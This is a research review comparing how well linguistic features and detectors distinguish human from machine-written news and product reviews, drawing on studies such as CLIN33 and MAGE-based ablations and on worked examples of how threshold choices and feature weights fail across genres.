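Yelp reviews are harder to classify than news, even for a classifier trained on them, but leaving them out of the training data lowers the score on them by only two points. The drop varies more between the two news domains. It is less than four points for XSum but twenty for TLDR, even though the classifier tested on TLDR has trained on XSum. These figures don't show how well a classifier trained only on news would do on reviews, because the one tested on unseen Yelp reviews has trained on both news domains and seven others, including opinions from a Reddit debating forum.

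Removing the three vocabulary features lowered the score on all ten unseen domains, by between 2.0 points on Wikipedia paragraphs and 27.8 on XSum. No other group of features helped on all ten. The next most useful group on XSum and Yelp was compressibility and entropy, which also partly reflect repetition. Removing them lowered the score by 3.9 points on XSum and 2.7 on Yelp, but raised it by 0.8 on TLDR.

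How much lexical richness helps also depends on the model that wrote the text. When the researchers trained and tested a classifier on one family of models at a time, removing lexical richness lowered the score by 9.5 points for Google's FLAN-T5 models but slightly raised it for OpenAI's and GLM's. When a family was absent from the training data, removing lexical richness lowered the score in every case, by 12.1 points for OpenAI's models. Vocabulary therefore seems most useful for detecting text from model families that weren't in the training data.

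Classification was much harder when a domain and a model family were left out at the same time. Averaged over seven model families, macro F1 was 0.744 on XSum, 0.574 on Yelp and 0.485 on TLDR. The average AUROC over all 70 combinations of domain and family was still 0.951, so much of the loss in F1 again seems to come from the threshold.

To test the classifier on new material, the researchers used four domains outside the original ten, with machine texts by GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6-sol. With all 284 features, the classifier had a macro F1 of 81.1%. Removing lexical richness lowered this to 57.5%, while using only the three vocabulary features raised it to 89.4%. The other 281 features apparently reduced performance overall, presumably because their weights from the old domains were wrong for the new ones.

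The new domains include news from CNN and film reviews from IMDb. With all 284 features, the scores were:

| | GPT-4: macro F1 (AUROC) | GPT-5.6-sol: macro F1 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news | 0.979 (0.999) | 0.993 (1.000) |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.905 (0.985) | 0.815 (0.874) |

The newer model made the reviews harder to detect but not the news. Changing the threshold would not fully restore detection of the reviews, because AUROC fell as well. IMDb reviews are only a rough guide to product reviews, since they are usually much longer than a typical Amazon review, which is a few dozen words. The scores also don't measure how much of the difference comes from vocabulary.

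### How robust are the vocabulary features?

The researchers conclude that lexical richness is a robust signal across models and domains. The ablations show that it is robust within this collection, but whether it would be equally useful elsewhere depends on what the three features measure. There is some reason for doubt, since Xia and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in MATTR and a detector's accuracy on new domains.

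Length is one possible confounder. If the football reports are typical of XSum, the classifier can learn to associate a high TTR with machine text simply because the machine texts are short. Removing TTR could then lower the score even though the classifier also has direct measures of length, such as the number of tokens. Raw counts vary enormously between domains, while TTR always lies between 0 and 1 and may carry the same information in a form that transfers better. On unseen XSum, removing the six surface features, which are mostly counts of this kind, improved the score by 1.9 points.

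A detector that had learned this rule would tend to misclassify long machine-written articles. In the Danish study by Johansen and Baumann, DeepSeek's rewrites were longer than the journalists' versions, so their plain TTR would tend to be lower. Text length might also explain the near-perfect scores on CNN, if the models wrote much shorter articles than the journalists. Repeating the tests with MATTR, or with all texts cut to the same length, would show how much of the signal remains.

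The rare-word feature raises a different problem, because its value depends on which other texts are in the split. In news, many rare words are probably surnames, such as "Zschusschen" in the Raith report. In reviews, misspellings such as "yummie" might count as rare words. A surname or misspelling could stop being rare if the other texts changed.

The way *MAGE* was built could also inflate the difference, since many models continue the same human opening. The researchers report no test of this, so it is only an inference from the design. Models given the same 30 words about a restaurant may well mention some of the same dishes. When two of them use the same unusual word, it no longer counts as unique for either. The human text can lose unique words in the same way, but it may share fewer words with the machine texts.

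A made-up calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every text has ten unusual words after the opening. For each of them, the chance that another version also contains it is 10% between two models and 2% between a model and the human writer, and all these chances are independent. With one human and one machine version in the split, each text keeps an average of 9.8 unique words. With 30 machine versions, the averages become:

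human: 10 × 0.98³⁰ ≈ 5.5

machine: 10 × 0.98 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.5

A difference of five words has appeared even though no text has become more or less varied. The difference reflects how much the models resemble each other, but a detector checking a single review won't have 29 other versions of it to compare. The effect in the actual data would be smaller if the continuations of one opening are spread over the training, validation and test splits.

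The test on new domains suggests that inflation isn't the whole explanation. It has at most two machine versions of each human text, which would produce a difference of less than one word with the same made-up chances. Yet the three vocabulary features alone reached 89.4% on this test. However, the test has only 200 human texts per domain, and many more words occur just once in a small split. The training split has 343,071 texts, so the same review could have a low rare-word count there and a high one in the new test.

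The ratio of human to machine texts could also distort the comparison between news and reviews. The training data has six machine texts for every human one in XSum, but more human than machine texts in Yelp (31,827 against 22,929). An unusual word in a customer's review therefore has many more chances to appear in another customer's review, which makes the human reviews look less distinctive. This may partly explain why removing lexical richness lowers performance less than half as much on unseen Yelp as on unseen XSum.

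Using the rare-word count in practice would require a fixed reference collection, because in a split of one review, every word the reviewer doesn't repeat is unique. The results would then depend on the collection chosen. For example, "yummie" would look rarer against news than against restaurant reviews. The published ablations remove TTR, lexical density and the rare-word count only as a group, so they can't show which of the three contributes most, or whether it is the same one in news as in reviews.

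## How do sentence length, tense, pronouns and tone differ by genre?

In both news and reviews, people seem to use more past tense and punctuation than language models do. Researchers have measured most other features of grammar and tone fairly well in news but hardly at all in reviews. Such results can go out of date quickly. For example, some early models wrote shorter sentences than journalists in news, while more recent models write longer ones.

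Several features depend on whether the model is a base model, which has only learned to continue a text, or a chat model, which has also been trained to follow instructions.

| Feature | Machine-written news, compared with human news | Machine-written reviews, compared with human reviews | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | Base models shorter, chat models longer | No strong difference | Unknown |
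| Spread of sentence lengths | Narrower | Some difference, direction not reported | Probably |
| Past tense | Less | Less | Yes |
| Pronouns | Base models more, chat models unclear | No direct count | Unmeasured |
| Punctuation | Usually less | Less | Yes |
| Positive tone | Base models slightly more | No separate measure | Unmeasured |
| Readability | Studies disagree | Studies disagree | Yes, within each study |

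### A competition covering both genres

The best side-by-side evidence comes from CLIN33, a 2023 competition in detecting machine text, which Fivez, Daelemans and colleagues describe in *The CLIN33 Shared Task* (2024). For each language, English and Dutch, the organisers collected 200 human and 200 machine texts in both news and product reviews. They also included tweets and smaller sets of poems and newspaper columns.

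The human news came from the *New York Times* and the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, and dated from 2000 to 2007. The English reviews came from Amazon, while the Dutch ones were book reviews. All were 200 to 400 words long, far longer than the average Amazon review. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each wrote half of the machine texts in both genres.

The prompts for the two genres were very different. For news, the model received a headline and a word count, and had to write "in a human style" with simple vocabulary and varied sentence lengths. The prompt also asked for low perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. The organisers had wanted high perplexity but made a copying error. They report that the error did no harm, and that the other style instructions raised perplexity enough to mislead open-source detectors that rely on perplexity alone.

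For reviews, the model had to rewrite a real review in the style of other real reviews, including their odd spelling and incoherent structure. One result begins "I scooped up this desk cause it looked snazzy" and includes a complaint about screws that don't fit. The model had a customer's full review to work from, but only a headline for news.

Four teams took part. They received a sample of the test texts to develop their systems with, but no separate training set. Their accuracy, where guessing would give 0.50, was:

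| System | English news | English reviews | Dutch news | Dutch reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Halteren | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| DetecTUM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Elsevier | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| NLP M&S | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Every system did worse on reviews, by 15 to 24 percentage points. With 400 texts per genre and language, the sampling error is about two points, too small to explain the gap. But the prompts could explain some of it. In a Russian experiment, Kirichenko gave the same models the same tasks in different wording, and the average scores from all four detection methods shifted.

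But style samples in a prompt don't necessarily hide machine text. The organisers also gave the models real columns to imitate, and two detection systems still reached 0.99 on the English columns. The models wrote those columns on new topics, with a target of over 1,000 words, while the reviews were shorter and reused a customer's content. The competition's results therefore can't separate the effects of rewriting and length from the effect of genre.

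### Sentence length has changed direction in news

Hans van Halteren, who competed alone, measured how well single features separate human from machine text:

separation = |m₁ − m₂| / (s₁ + s₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the feature's averages in human and machine text, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. In English news, the machine sentences were longer and much more uniform in length, and Dutch news showed similar effects. Sentences of 5, 10 and 30 words have the same average length as sentences of 14, 15 and 16 words, but their lengths vary much more. The models wrote uniform sentences even though the prompt asked for varied ones.

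In reviews, all the features separated human from machine text much less clearly. Average sentence length was no longer among the best features, but the difference in length between neighbouring sentences still was. Van Halteren doesn't say whether this difference was larger in human or machine text. The feature would often be useless for reviews, since half of the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined had fewer than two sentences.

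Repetition was one of the strongest signals in Dutch news, and much stronger than any review feature. Van Halteren compared the words in the first and last thirds of each article, using a similarity score that is 0 when they share no words. The average was about 0.16 for journalists and 0.40 for the models, with standard deviations of around 0.12, so the separation was 1.0. If the scores followed bell curves, this feature alone would give an AUROC of about 0.92. Van Halteren attributes the difference to journalists adding detail towards the end of an article, while the models repeat earlier information.

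Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, found the opposite for average sentence length. They collected the opening paragraphs of 13,371 *New York Times* articles. About a quarter of the articles were reviews, editorials, obituaries and other pieces outside ordinary news. Six base models from 2023 wrote their own openings from the headline and the first three words. About 12% of the human sentences had more than 40 words, compared with 5% of those by the largest model, LLaMA 65B. Sentences of 11 to 30 words made up half of the human text and 63% of that model's.

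Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the experiment with chat models and *New York Times* articles from 2025. The new models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three versions of Qwen 2.5. Sentence length in tokens was:

| Writers | Average sentence length | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
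| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Chat models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

The journalists' sentence length barely changed, while the models went from writing shorter sentences than the journalists to writing longer ones. A detector that had learned from the 2023 texts to treat short sentences as a sign of machine writing would therefore be wrong about the later texts.

The main reason is more likely to be training to follow instructions than the models' age. In CLIN33, ChatGPT and GPT-4 already wrote longer sentences than journalists, while base models from the same year wrote shorter ones. The prompts also differed. Gude and colleagues asked for a paragraph of several sentences and suggested two or three, which may have encouraged the models to put more into each.

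The spread of sentence lengths looks more stable. It was narrower in machine-written news in both CLIN33 and the base-model experiment, and the near absence of short sentences suggests it still is in the newer models. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) lists "burstiness", which usually means variation in sentence length, among its five most useful features overall. It covers five domains, including Wikipedia and Reddit, but not news or product reviews. Even the chat models Gude and colleagues tested date from 2024, so they are a rough guide to the models of late 2026.

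### Past tense is a human marker, and pronouns may not be

The DetecTUM team calculated 134 features for each CLIN33 text and correlated them with the text's label. The team published only the features that were statistically significant and held across languages and domains. These appear in a colour chart without printed values, so readers can see the direction of each correlation but only roughly how strong it is.

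Human texts had a larger share of past-tense verbs, and more numerals and proper nouns, than machine-written texts. In the invented council report, four of the five main verbs that carry a tense are in the past ("voted", "said", "opened" and a second "said") and one is in the present ("needs"), compared with two of five in the past in the kettle review. News and reviews can therefore differ greatly in how often they use the past tense, even if human texts use it more in both genres.

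A headline alone gives a model few events to report, so the model may fill the space with comment. Fivez and colleagues print an example, a machine-written article about the Russian company Gazprom, whose last paragraph describes no events. In it, the saga "paints a picture" of a tense relationship, and observers "will be watching closely". The review prompt included a customer's experience to retell, so the tense signal was probably weaker than it would be in a review invented from a product listing. Gude and colleagues don't report tense, so it is unclear whether newer models still use the past tense less.

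The use of numerals again depends on the type of model. The base models that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested used more numerals in news than journalists did (1.95–2.05% of words, against 1.77%). The chat models in CLIN33 and in the Danish news study used fewer than people did. Gude and colleagues also found that newer models tend to avoid names, dates and measures, and suspect that this is a way of avoiding factual errors.

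The base models also used more pronouns than journalists, at 6.1–7.3% of words against 5.3%. First- and second-person pronouns were among the features that most distinguished the 2023 models from the 2025 ones, so chat models probably use fewer of them, but it is unclear whether they use fewer than journalists. Pronouns don't appear in DetecTUM's chart, which suggests that they were not a consistent signal across genres.

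The evidence for reviews is only indirect. *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared human and ChatGPT writing in 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines. According to *MAiDE-up* (2024), the human reviews came from an existing collection of truthful and deliberately false ones. In both genres, the machine text was more "analytic". The usual index of analytic style rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns and auxiliary verbs, so ChatGPT may have used fewer pronouns, but the index could also rise for other reasons.

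In other genres, recent chat models clearly use fewer pronouns than people. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with a language model had about half as many pronouns as those written without one. Even when the model was supposed to make only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31–56%. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that first-person pronouns and contractions are typical of student reports from before such models existed.

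A chatbot could remove pronouns from an essay but add them to a product review. Customers often leave out "I", as in "Bought this kettle", and a model that writes complete sentences would put it back.

### Punctuation works better in reviews, and readability depends on the prompt

DetecTUM found that more punctuation generally indicated a human writer, except for quotation marks. The pattern was visible in most genres but clearest in tweets and reviews, where people seldom quote anybody. Some of these features were raw counts, which rise with text length, but the chart also includes punctuation as a share of all tokens.

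In the base-model news experiment, punctuation made up 11.9% of the journalists' tokens, 10.8–11.4% of those from five of the models, and 12.1% of those from the sixth, Falcon. Gude and colleagues report that the newer models use less varied punctuation than the 2023 ones. GPT-4o in particular used few dashes or semicolons and rarely quoted anyone, which is unusual for news.

Van Halteren found more single quotation marks in machine-written English reviews than in human ones, but not in Dutch. This is probably because the same character serves as an apostrophe. Many customers type "doesnt", while a model tends to write "doesn't", and Dutch has fewer such contractions. Punctuation can also reflect how researchers prepared the texts. In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) warn that a feature for stray spaces may pick up not only typing mistakes but also traces of processing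 by the model or the researchers.

Readability formulas combine sentence length with word length. The best known is the Flesch reading ease score:

Flesch = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher readability score means an easier text. The score falls by about four points if average sentence length grows from 22 to 26 words, and by about 8.5 points if words average 0.1 more syllables. Readability therefore partly duplicates the sentence-length signal and can reverse direction when that signal does.

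In English, DetecTUM's readability scores were slightly higher for machine-written news, reviews and tweets than for human ones. For columns, the human texts scored much higher. The team took higher scores to mean easier reading, and concluded that machine-written news and reviews were more readable while human columns were less so. But one of the measures it names is the Gunning fog index, on which a higher score means a harder text. Without the values, it's hard to be sure which texts were easier to read. The slight difference in English news and reviews didn't appear in Dutch.

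Markowitz and colleagues found machine text less readable than human text in both hotel reviews and headlines. CLIN33, the other study that covers both genres, found it more readable in both. The CLIN33 news prompt asked for simple vocabulary, and its review prompt asked the model to copy customers' writing, which could explain the difference. *Cross-Prompt Generalization in Detecting AI-Generated Fake News Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Vera-Jimenez, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026) compared real news with machine-written articles from three different prompts and found the machine text less readable, as Markowitz and colleagues did.

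Chat models' grammar gives some reason to expect their text to be harder to read without such instructions. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) gave six models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with the writer's own continuation on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. Chat models used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations as people, according to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). Nominalisations are nouns made from other words, such as "flexibility" from "flexible", and they tend to be long.

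The chat models also used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people. These clauses lengthen sentences, as when "killing all on board" is added to a sentence about a plane crash in the news texts of Gude and colleagues. *Students' Statistics Writing* confirms the high rates of nominalisations and participles, but *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* found no excess of participial modifiers in news written by base models. The excess in chat models therefore looks like another effect of training models to follow instructions. *Do LLMs write like humans?* includes news but not product reviews, so it can't show whether these habits persist when a model imitates a customer.

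Grammar also varies widely between individual writers, which averages don't show. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* found that individual journalists differed more from one another than each did from a model. A feature that separates two large collections of news may therefore be of little use for judging one reporter's article.

### Positive tone is mostly a finding about older news models

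Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used a program that assigns each text one main emotion. It labelled 8.3% of the human news openings as joyful and 10.8% as fearful, compared with 8.5–9.8% and 8.3–9.3% of the base models' openings. The models' openings were slightly more cheerful, but over half of all the texts were neutral, and a difference of one or two points helps little in judging a single article.

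Later studies looked at how strong the emotion is more than whether it is positive. Vera-Jimenez and colleagues found machine-written news less emotionally intense than real news. Markowitz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's headlines and hotel reviews were more emotional than people's. The news results conflict, but headlines may well differ from full articles, and the studies used different models and prompts.

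In a review, the star rating largely determines whether the tone should be positive. The newsletter Science Says summarises a study in which hotel reviews became 9% longer with the help of AI, and those with one or two stars became more negative. That would fit a model that exaggerates whatever opinion the customer already has. If so, averaging over all ratings could hide the change in tone, and a detector would need to compare reviews with the same rating. CLIN33 didn't measure tone.

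Together, these features can still distinguish human from machine-written text very well within one genre. Kirichenko reports that the detectors of Vera-Jimenez and colleagues scored AUROCs of 0.988 to 1.000 when the prompt changed. However, human and machine-written news can differ in source and formatting as well as in style. In Kirichenko's own Russian collection, source alone distinguished human from machine-written text almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0000.

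### Guessing the genre first

If signals differ between genres, a detector could first identify the genre and then apply rules made for it. Two of the CLIN33 systems did this. The team from Elsevier, a scientific publisher, trained a genre classifier on 5,000 texts per genre and reported 96% accuracy. The team then sent each text to one of several detectors. English news went to a ready-made detector trained on the MAGE collection, which includes news. Reviews in both languages went to a detector trained on scientific papers.

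On English news, Elsevier scored 0.98, against 0.93 for DetecTUM, which used one classifier for all genres and both languages. On reviews, Elsevier scored three points lower than DetecTUM in both languages. Elsevier recognised reviews but then passed them to a detector trained on scientific papers, which limited the benefit of recognising them.

Van Halteren's system used 374 features to classify first a text's genre and then its author. It had separate models for news, reviews and tweets, and a general model trained on all three. If the genre classifier's confidence was 0.95 or lower, the system used the general model. It then combined the result with that of a second classifier, which used only word counts.

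The genre classifier correctly identified most reviews but only about a third of the news articles, and it labelled most columns as reviews. These mistakes lowered accuracy by 0.06 in Dutch compared with using the true genres. In English they raised it by 0.03, because the general model handled the columns better than the review model did.

In both languages, the news model beat the general model on news, but the general model beat the review model on reviews. This may be because news has a few strong signals that a model can learn from a small sample, while reviews have weaker signals that take more examples to learn than the competition provided. The word-count classifier alone beat the general model in both genres and both languages.

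## How does a detector trained on one genre go wrong on the other?

A detector trained on news can fail on reviews in three ways. If only a feature's baseline level changes, the detector still ranks most machine texts above most human ones, and a new threshold fixes it. If the difference between human and machine text on that feature shrinks, that limits how well any threshold can work. If the difference reverses, the detector does worse than guessing. Researchers have found all three failures in tests, though mostly between genres other than news and product reviews.

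### One rule for sentence length

Suppose a detector looks only at average sentence length (all the numbers in this example are invented). In news, people average 24 words per sentence and machines 18, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The best threshold is halfway between them, so the rule is "above 21 means human". Each average lies 0.75 standard deviations from the threshold, which makes the rule right for 77% of the articles in each group. The chance that a random human article has longer sentences than a random machine one is

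AUROC = Φ(6 / (4√2)) ≈ 0.86

where 6 is the signal and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its average.

Now somebody applies the same rule to reviews, half written by humans and half by machines. The table shows three possibilities, all with the same standard deviation of 4.

| Texts | Human average | Machine average | AUROC | Accuracy at 21 | Human texts flagged at 21 | Accuracy at 12 |
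|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 24 | 18 | 0.86 | 77% | 23% | 53% |
| Reviews, baseline level moves | 15 | 9 | 0.86 | 53% | 93% | 77% |
| Reviews, signal shrinks | 13 | 11 | 0.64 | 51% | 98% | 60% |
| Reviews, signal reverses | 9 | 15 | 0.14 | 47% | 99.9% | 23% |

When the baseline sentence length shifts, human and machine sentences both get nine words shorter. The texts stay in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.86, but nearly all of them now fall below the 21-word threshold. Accuracy drops from 77% to 53%, and macro F1 from 0.77 to 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 12 words restores accuracy to 77%.

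When the signal shrinks, moving the threshold to 12 still helps, but this feature can reach at most 60%. A wider spread of values can limit the feature in the same way, even with a signal of six words. The average from a two-sentence review is much noisier than the average from a long article, and a standard deviation of 8 instead of 4 would lower AUROC to 0.70.

In the reversed case, no threshold makes "above means human" more than 50% accurate, which is the accuracy of giving every review the same label. Switching the rule to "below 12 means human" would restore the 77% accuracy, but one needs some labelled reviews to discover that the rule is backwards.

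A detector trained on reviews makes the opposite error on news, where it misses most machine-written text. With the numbers from the baseline case, the rule "above 12 means human" flags about one human article in 700 but misses 93% of the machine-written ones. Accuracy is 53% whether the detector is trained on news and tested on reviews or the reverse, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is flagging human text or missing machine text.

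### When AUROC and F1 disagree

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, describe a detector that ranked texts almost perfectly but had a badly placed threshold. They had Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma write local news from HuffPost headlines, and cut these articles and the original human ones to about 150 words. They tested two RoBERTa detectors on 3,597 machine and 1,199 human articles. One had been trained on a varied collection that included Reddit and other web text, and the other on human and ChatGPT answers to questions.

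| Training texts | AUROC | Machine articles caught | Human articles flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied web text | 0.995 | 48% | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| Questions and answers | 0.806 | 99.7% | 43% | 0.83 |

Macro F1 ranks the two detectors in the wrong order. The detector trained on web text is far better at separating machine-written news from human-written news, but its scores for machine-written news are mostly below the default threshold of 0.5. The detector trained on questions and answers gets the higher F1 partly because three quarters of the test articles are machine-written, so a detector that flags too many articles is still usually right.

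A different threshold would do little to improve the question-and-answer detector. If it ranked articles at random within the group it flags and within the group it passes, its AUROC would be about 0.78, close to the reported 0.806. Raising the threshold would therefore clear similar shares of the human and machine-written articles it now flags. The signal itself seems to be weaker on these articles, as Morloher and colleagues also conclude. The language models also differed between training and test, so neither detector's errors can be attributed to genre alone.

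The threshold problem is milder in averages over more domains. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, classifiers trained and tested on the same domain had an average AUROC of 0.986 and a macro F1 of 0.903. When the test domain was absent from training, AUROC fell only to 0.964, but F1 fell to 0.800. *MAGE* reports the same pattern for Longformer, which had an AUROC of 0.93 on unseen domains but misclassified many texts because its threshold was misplaced.

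### Weights learned in the wrong genre

A classifier with many features can suffer all three failures at once. If its score is a weighted sum, the gap between the average human and machine scores is

gap = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is the signal of one feature in the genre being tested and each w is a weight from the genre used in training. Suppose a news detector gives a weight of 1 to words per sentence and 2 to names per 100 words. In news, people write six more words per sentence and two more names than machines, so the gap is 6 + 4 = 10. In product reviews, the sentence signal is still six, but machines use three more names than people because the prompt contains the product's name. The gap is now 6 − 6 = 0. Both features are informative about reviews, but with these weights they cancel out. A new threshold can't fix that, though new weights could.

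Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, publish feature averages for three test collections, in which one can see each kind of change:

| Human / machine average | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch reading ease | 64 / 43 | 78 / 72 | 82 / 70 |
| Pronouns, share of words | 12.4% / 8.4% | 7.4% / 7.1% | 8.5% / 6.6% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

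PAN contains essays, news and fiction. COLING has a wider mix that includes news, Wikipedia and Reddit, and Ghostbuster has news, essays and creative writing. Human text is easier to read than machine text in all three, but COLING's machine text is easier to read than PAN's human text. A readability threshold halfway between PAN's human and machine averages would therefore label the typical machine text in COLING as human. A pronoun threshold set the same way would be 10.4%, and it would label the typical human text in COLING, at 7.4%, as machine-written. The difference in type-token ratio between human and machine text reverses between PAN and COLING, and the ratio doesn't separate the two in Ghostbuster. These are averages over mixed genres, so a different mix could have changed some of them.

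Pudasaini and colleagues also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. A support vector machine trained on PAN scored an F1 of 97 on PAN and 77 on COLING. Most of that drop reflects how hard COLING is for these features, because the same kind of classifier trained on COLING also scored 77 there. The change of collection hurt XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, more clearly. It scored 67 on COLING when trained on PAN and 79 when trained on COLING.

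Even those scores overstate the classifiers' performance. They appear to be F1 for the machine class only, and 6,280 of the 10,000 COLING texts in the researchers' error analysis were machine-written. A classifier that labelled every text "machine" would score 77. The best classifier trained on COLING scored 80 and wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-written.

The detector's most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The human texts it wrongly flagged as machine-written had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for those it correctly recognised. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words, about the average length of the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined. Few reviews that short have more than one paragraph, so a detector like this would probably flag many genuine customers' reviews because of their layout.

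Feature weights learned in some domains also hurt the linear classifiers in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* when they were tested on a new one. Removing the morphological features, which include tense and person, lowered macro F1 on Yelp by 1.3 points when the classifier had trained on Yelp, but raised it by 0.3 points when it hadn't. On XSum news, removing them lowered F1 by 0.2 points when the classifier had trained on XSum and raised it by 1.5 when it hadn't. These effects are small, but they suggest that the way the classifier learned to use these features in the other domains didn't carry over to news.

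### Fine-tuned models can be wrong and certain

A fine-tuned language model can also learn cues that hold in only one genre. Morloher and colleagues estimated how much each word shifted the score of the detector trained on web text. Words such as "if", "interested" and "questions" shifted it towards "machine", apparently because the models that generated the articles often ended them by inviting readers to get in touch. A fake product review is unlikely to end that way, so these words would help the detector less on reviews, or not at all.

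RoBERTa and a smaller detector both mistook one machine-written article for human writing, and invented names such as "Mesa County Courthouse" and "Thomas Biggs" counted as evidence of a human writer. This cue could reverse in product reviews if a model copies the product's name from its prompt while the customer just writes "it", but that is a guess from a single article. Xia and colleagues found that changes in pronouns, tense and passive voice were associated with drops in accuracy, but that their influence depended on the detector and the test.

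Fine-tuned models also tend to give extreme scores. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Across the ten tests, the models gave 99.4% of texts a machine probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. They gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95. Yet the average AUROC was 0.934.

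The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A human text at 0.96 and a machine text at 0.999 are in the right order, even though the detector labels both machine-written. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would clear hardly any of the wrongly flagged human texts. Any useful threshold must be higher than that, among scores that all look nearly certain to a user.

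Shen and colleagues also report how much machine text the detector catches if one sets the threshold to flag only 1% of human texts:

| Unseen domain | AUROC | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| XSum news | 0.825 | 27% |
| TLDR news | 0.933 | 63% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 51% |

When the detector had trained on all ten domains, the corresponding figures for the whole collection were 0.982 and 80%. XSum is the hardest of the ten unseen domains here, but the linear classifier in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features* did better on XSum than on Yelp. So whether news is easier than reviews depends on the detector, and perhaps on details of the data, since the linear classifier saw only texts that continued a human opening.

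### Predictable people and unpredictable machines

Predictability scores need a threshold too, and the usual predictability of human writing varies by genre. *Assaying on the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) compares several such scores on text by GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. To catch 95% of the machine text, a detector using log-probability also had to flag 26% of the human short stories, 60% of the human XSum news articles and 79% of the human computer code. It flagged more human text in genres where the next word was more predictable on average, because a model's preference for probable words distinguishes its text less there.

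The wording of a product review could make it look either human or machine-written. A language model would assign a high probability to the stock phrase "would buy again", but a lower one to "doesnt" and "moms" without their apostrophes. A clean, formulaic review by a real customer could so look more machine-like than a sloppy one.

A predictability score can also reverse, rating human text as more machine-like than machine text. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, trained three small models further on books by Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and five other authors, then had them continue real passages. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text from a general collection, but only 0.09 on the imitations by Qwen3-4B, which means it usually ranked the novelists' own writing as more machine-like than the imitations. Its AUROC on the other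 two models' imitations was 0.33 and 0.18.

The change of models and the extra training may explain much of this. Another factor is probably that many language models were trained on famous old novels, which would make the real passages unusually predictable, unlike customer reviews of a new product. Gao and colleagues tested something closer to a fake review by showing larger models one to three posts by a blogger and asking for another in the same style. Fast-DetectGPT scored between 0.58 and 0.99, depending on the model, so its signal weakened in some cases but never reversed. Plain log-probability did fall below chance, to 0.42, on GPT-4o's blog posts.

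They trained a classifier to tell human news from real Austen, using the internal activations of GPT-2, and then tested it on machine text. It rated machine-written news as less Austen-like than human news, but rated the Austen imitations as more Austen-like than her real prose. Part of their explanation, that a model imitating a style can overdo it, may apply more widely. The slangy desk review from CLIN33 could be an example, and a detector that takes slang as a sign of a human writer would get it wrong.

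### An audit by adverbs, names and sentence length

Most of these tests compare whole domains. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, instead grouped test texts by one feature at a time and measured how well detectors did on each group. Their data contains no news or product reviews. They used student essays from the OUTFOX collection, abstracts of scientific papers from IDMGSP, and English texts from M4 such as Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and scientific abstracts.

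Their main detector, LR-GLTR, is a logistic regression on 14 features that measure how predictable the words are. Four count how many words are among a language model's top 10, 100 or 1,000 guesses, or outside them. The other ten record how probable each word was compared with the most probable alternative. They trained one version on scientific abstracts from arXiv and another on the essays. They also tested two fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors, one of them OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a person or a machine had written a text. In an appendix, they test another detector, Binoculars.

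| Detector and training texts | Familiar texts, macro F1 | New texts, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LR-GLTR, arXiv | 0.95 | 0.60 on essays, 0.53 on IDMGSP abstracts |
| LR-GLTR, essays | 0.91 | 0.53 on IDMGSP abstracts |
| RoBERTa, arXiv | 0.99 | 0.33 on IDMGSP abstracts |
| OpenAI detector, GPT-2 text | 0.95 | 0.80 on IDMGSP abstracts |
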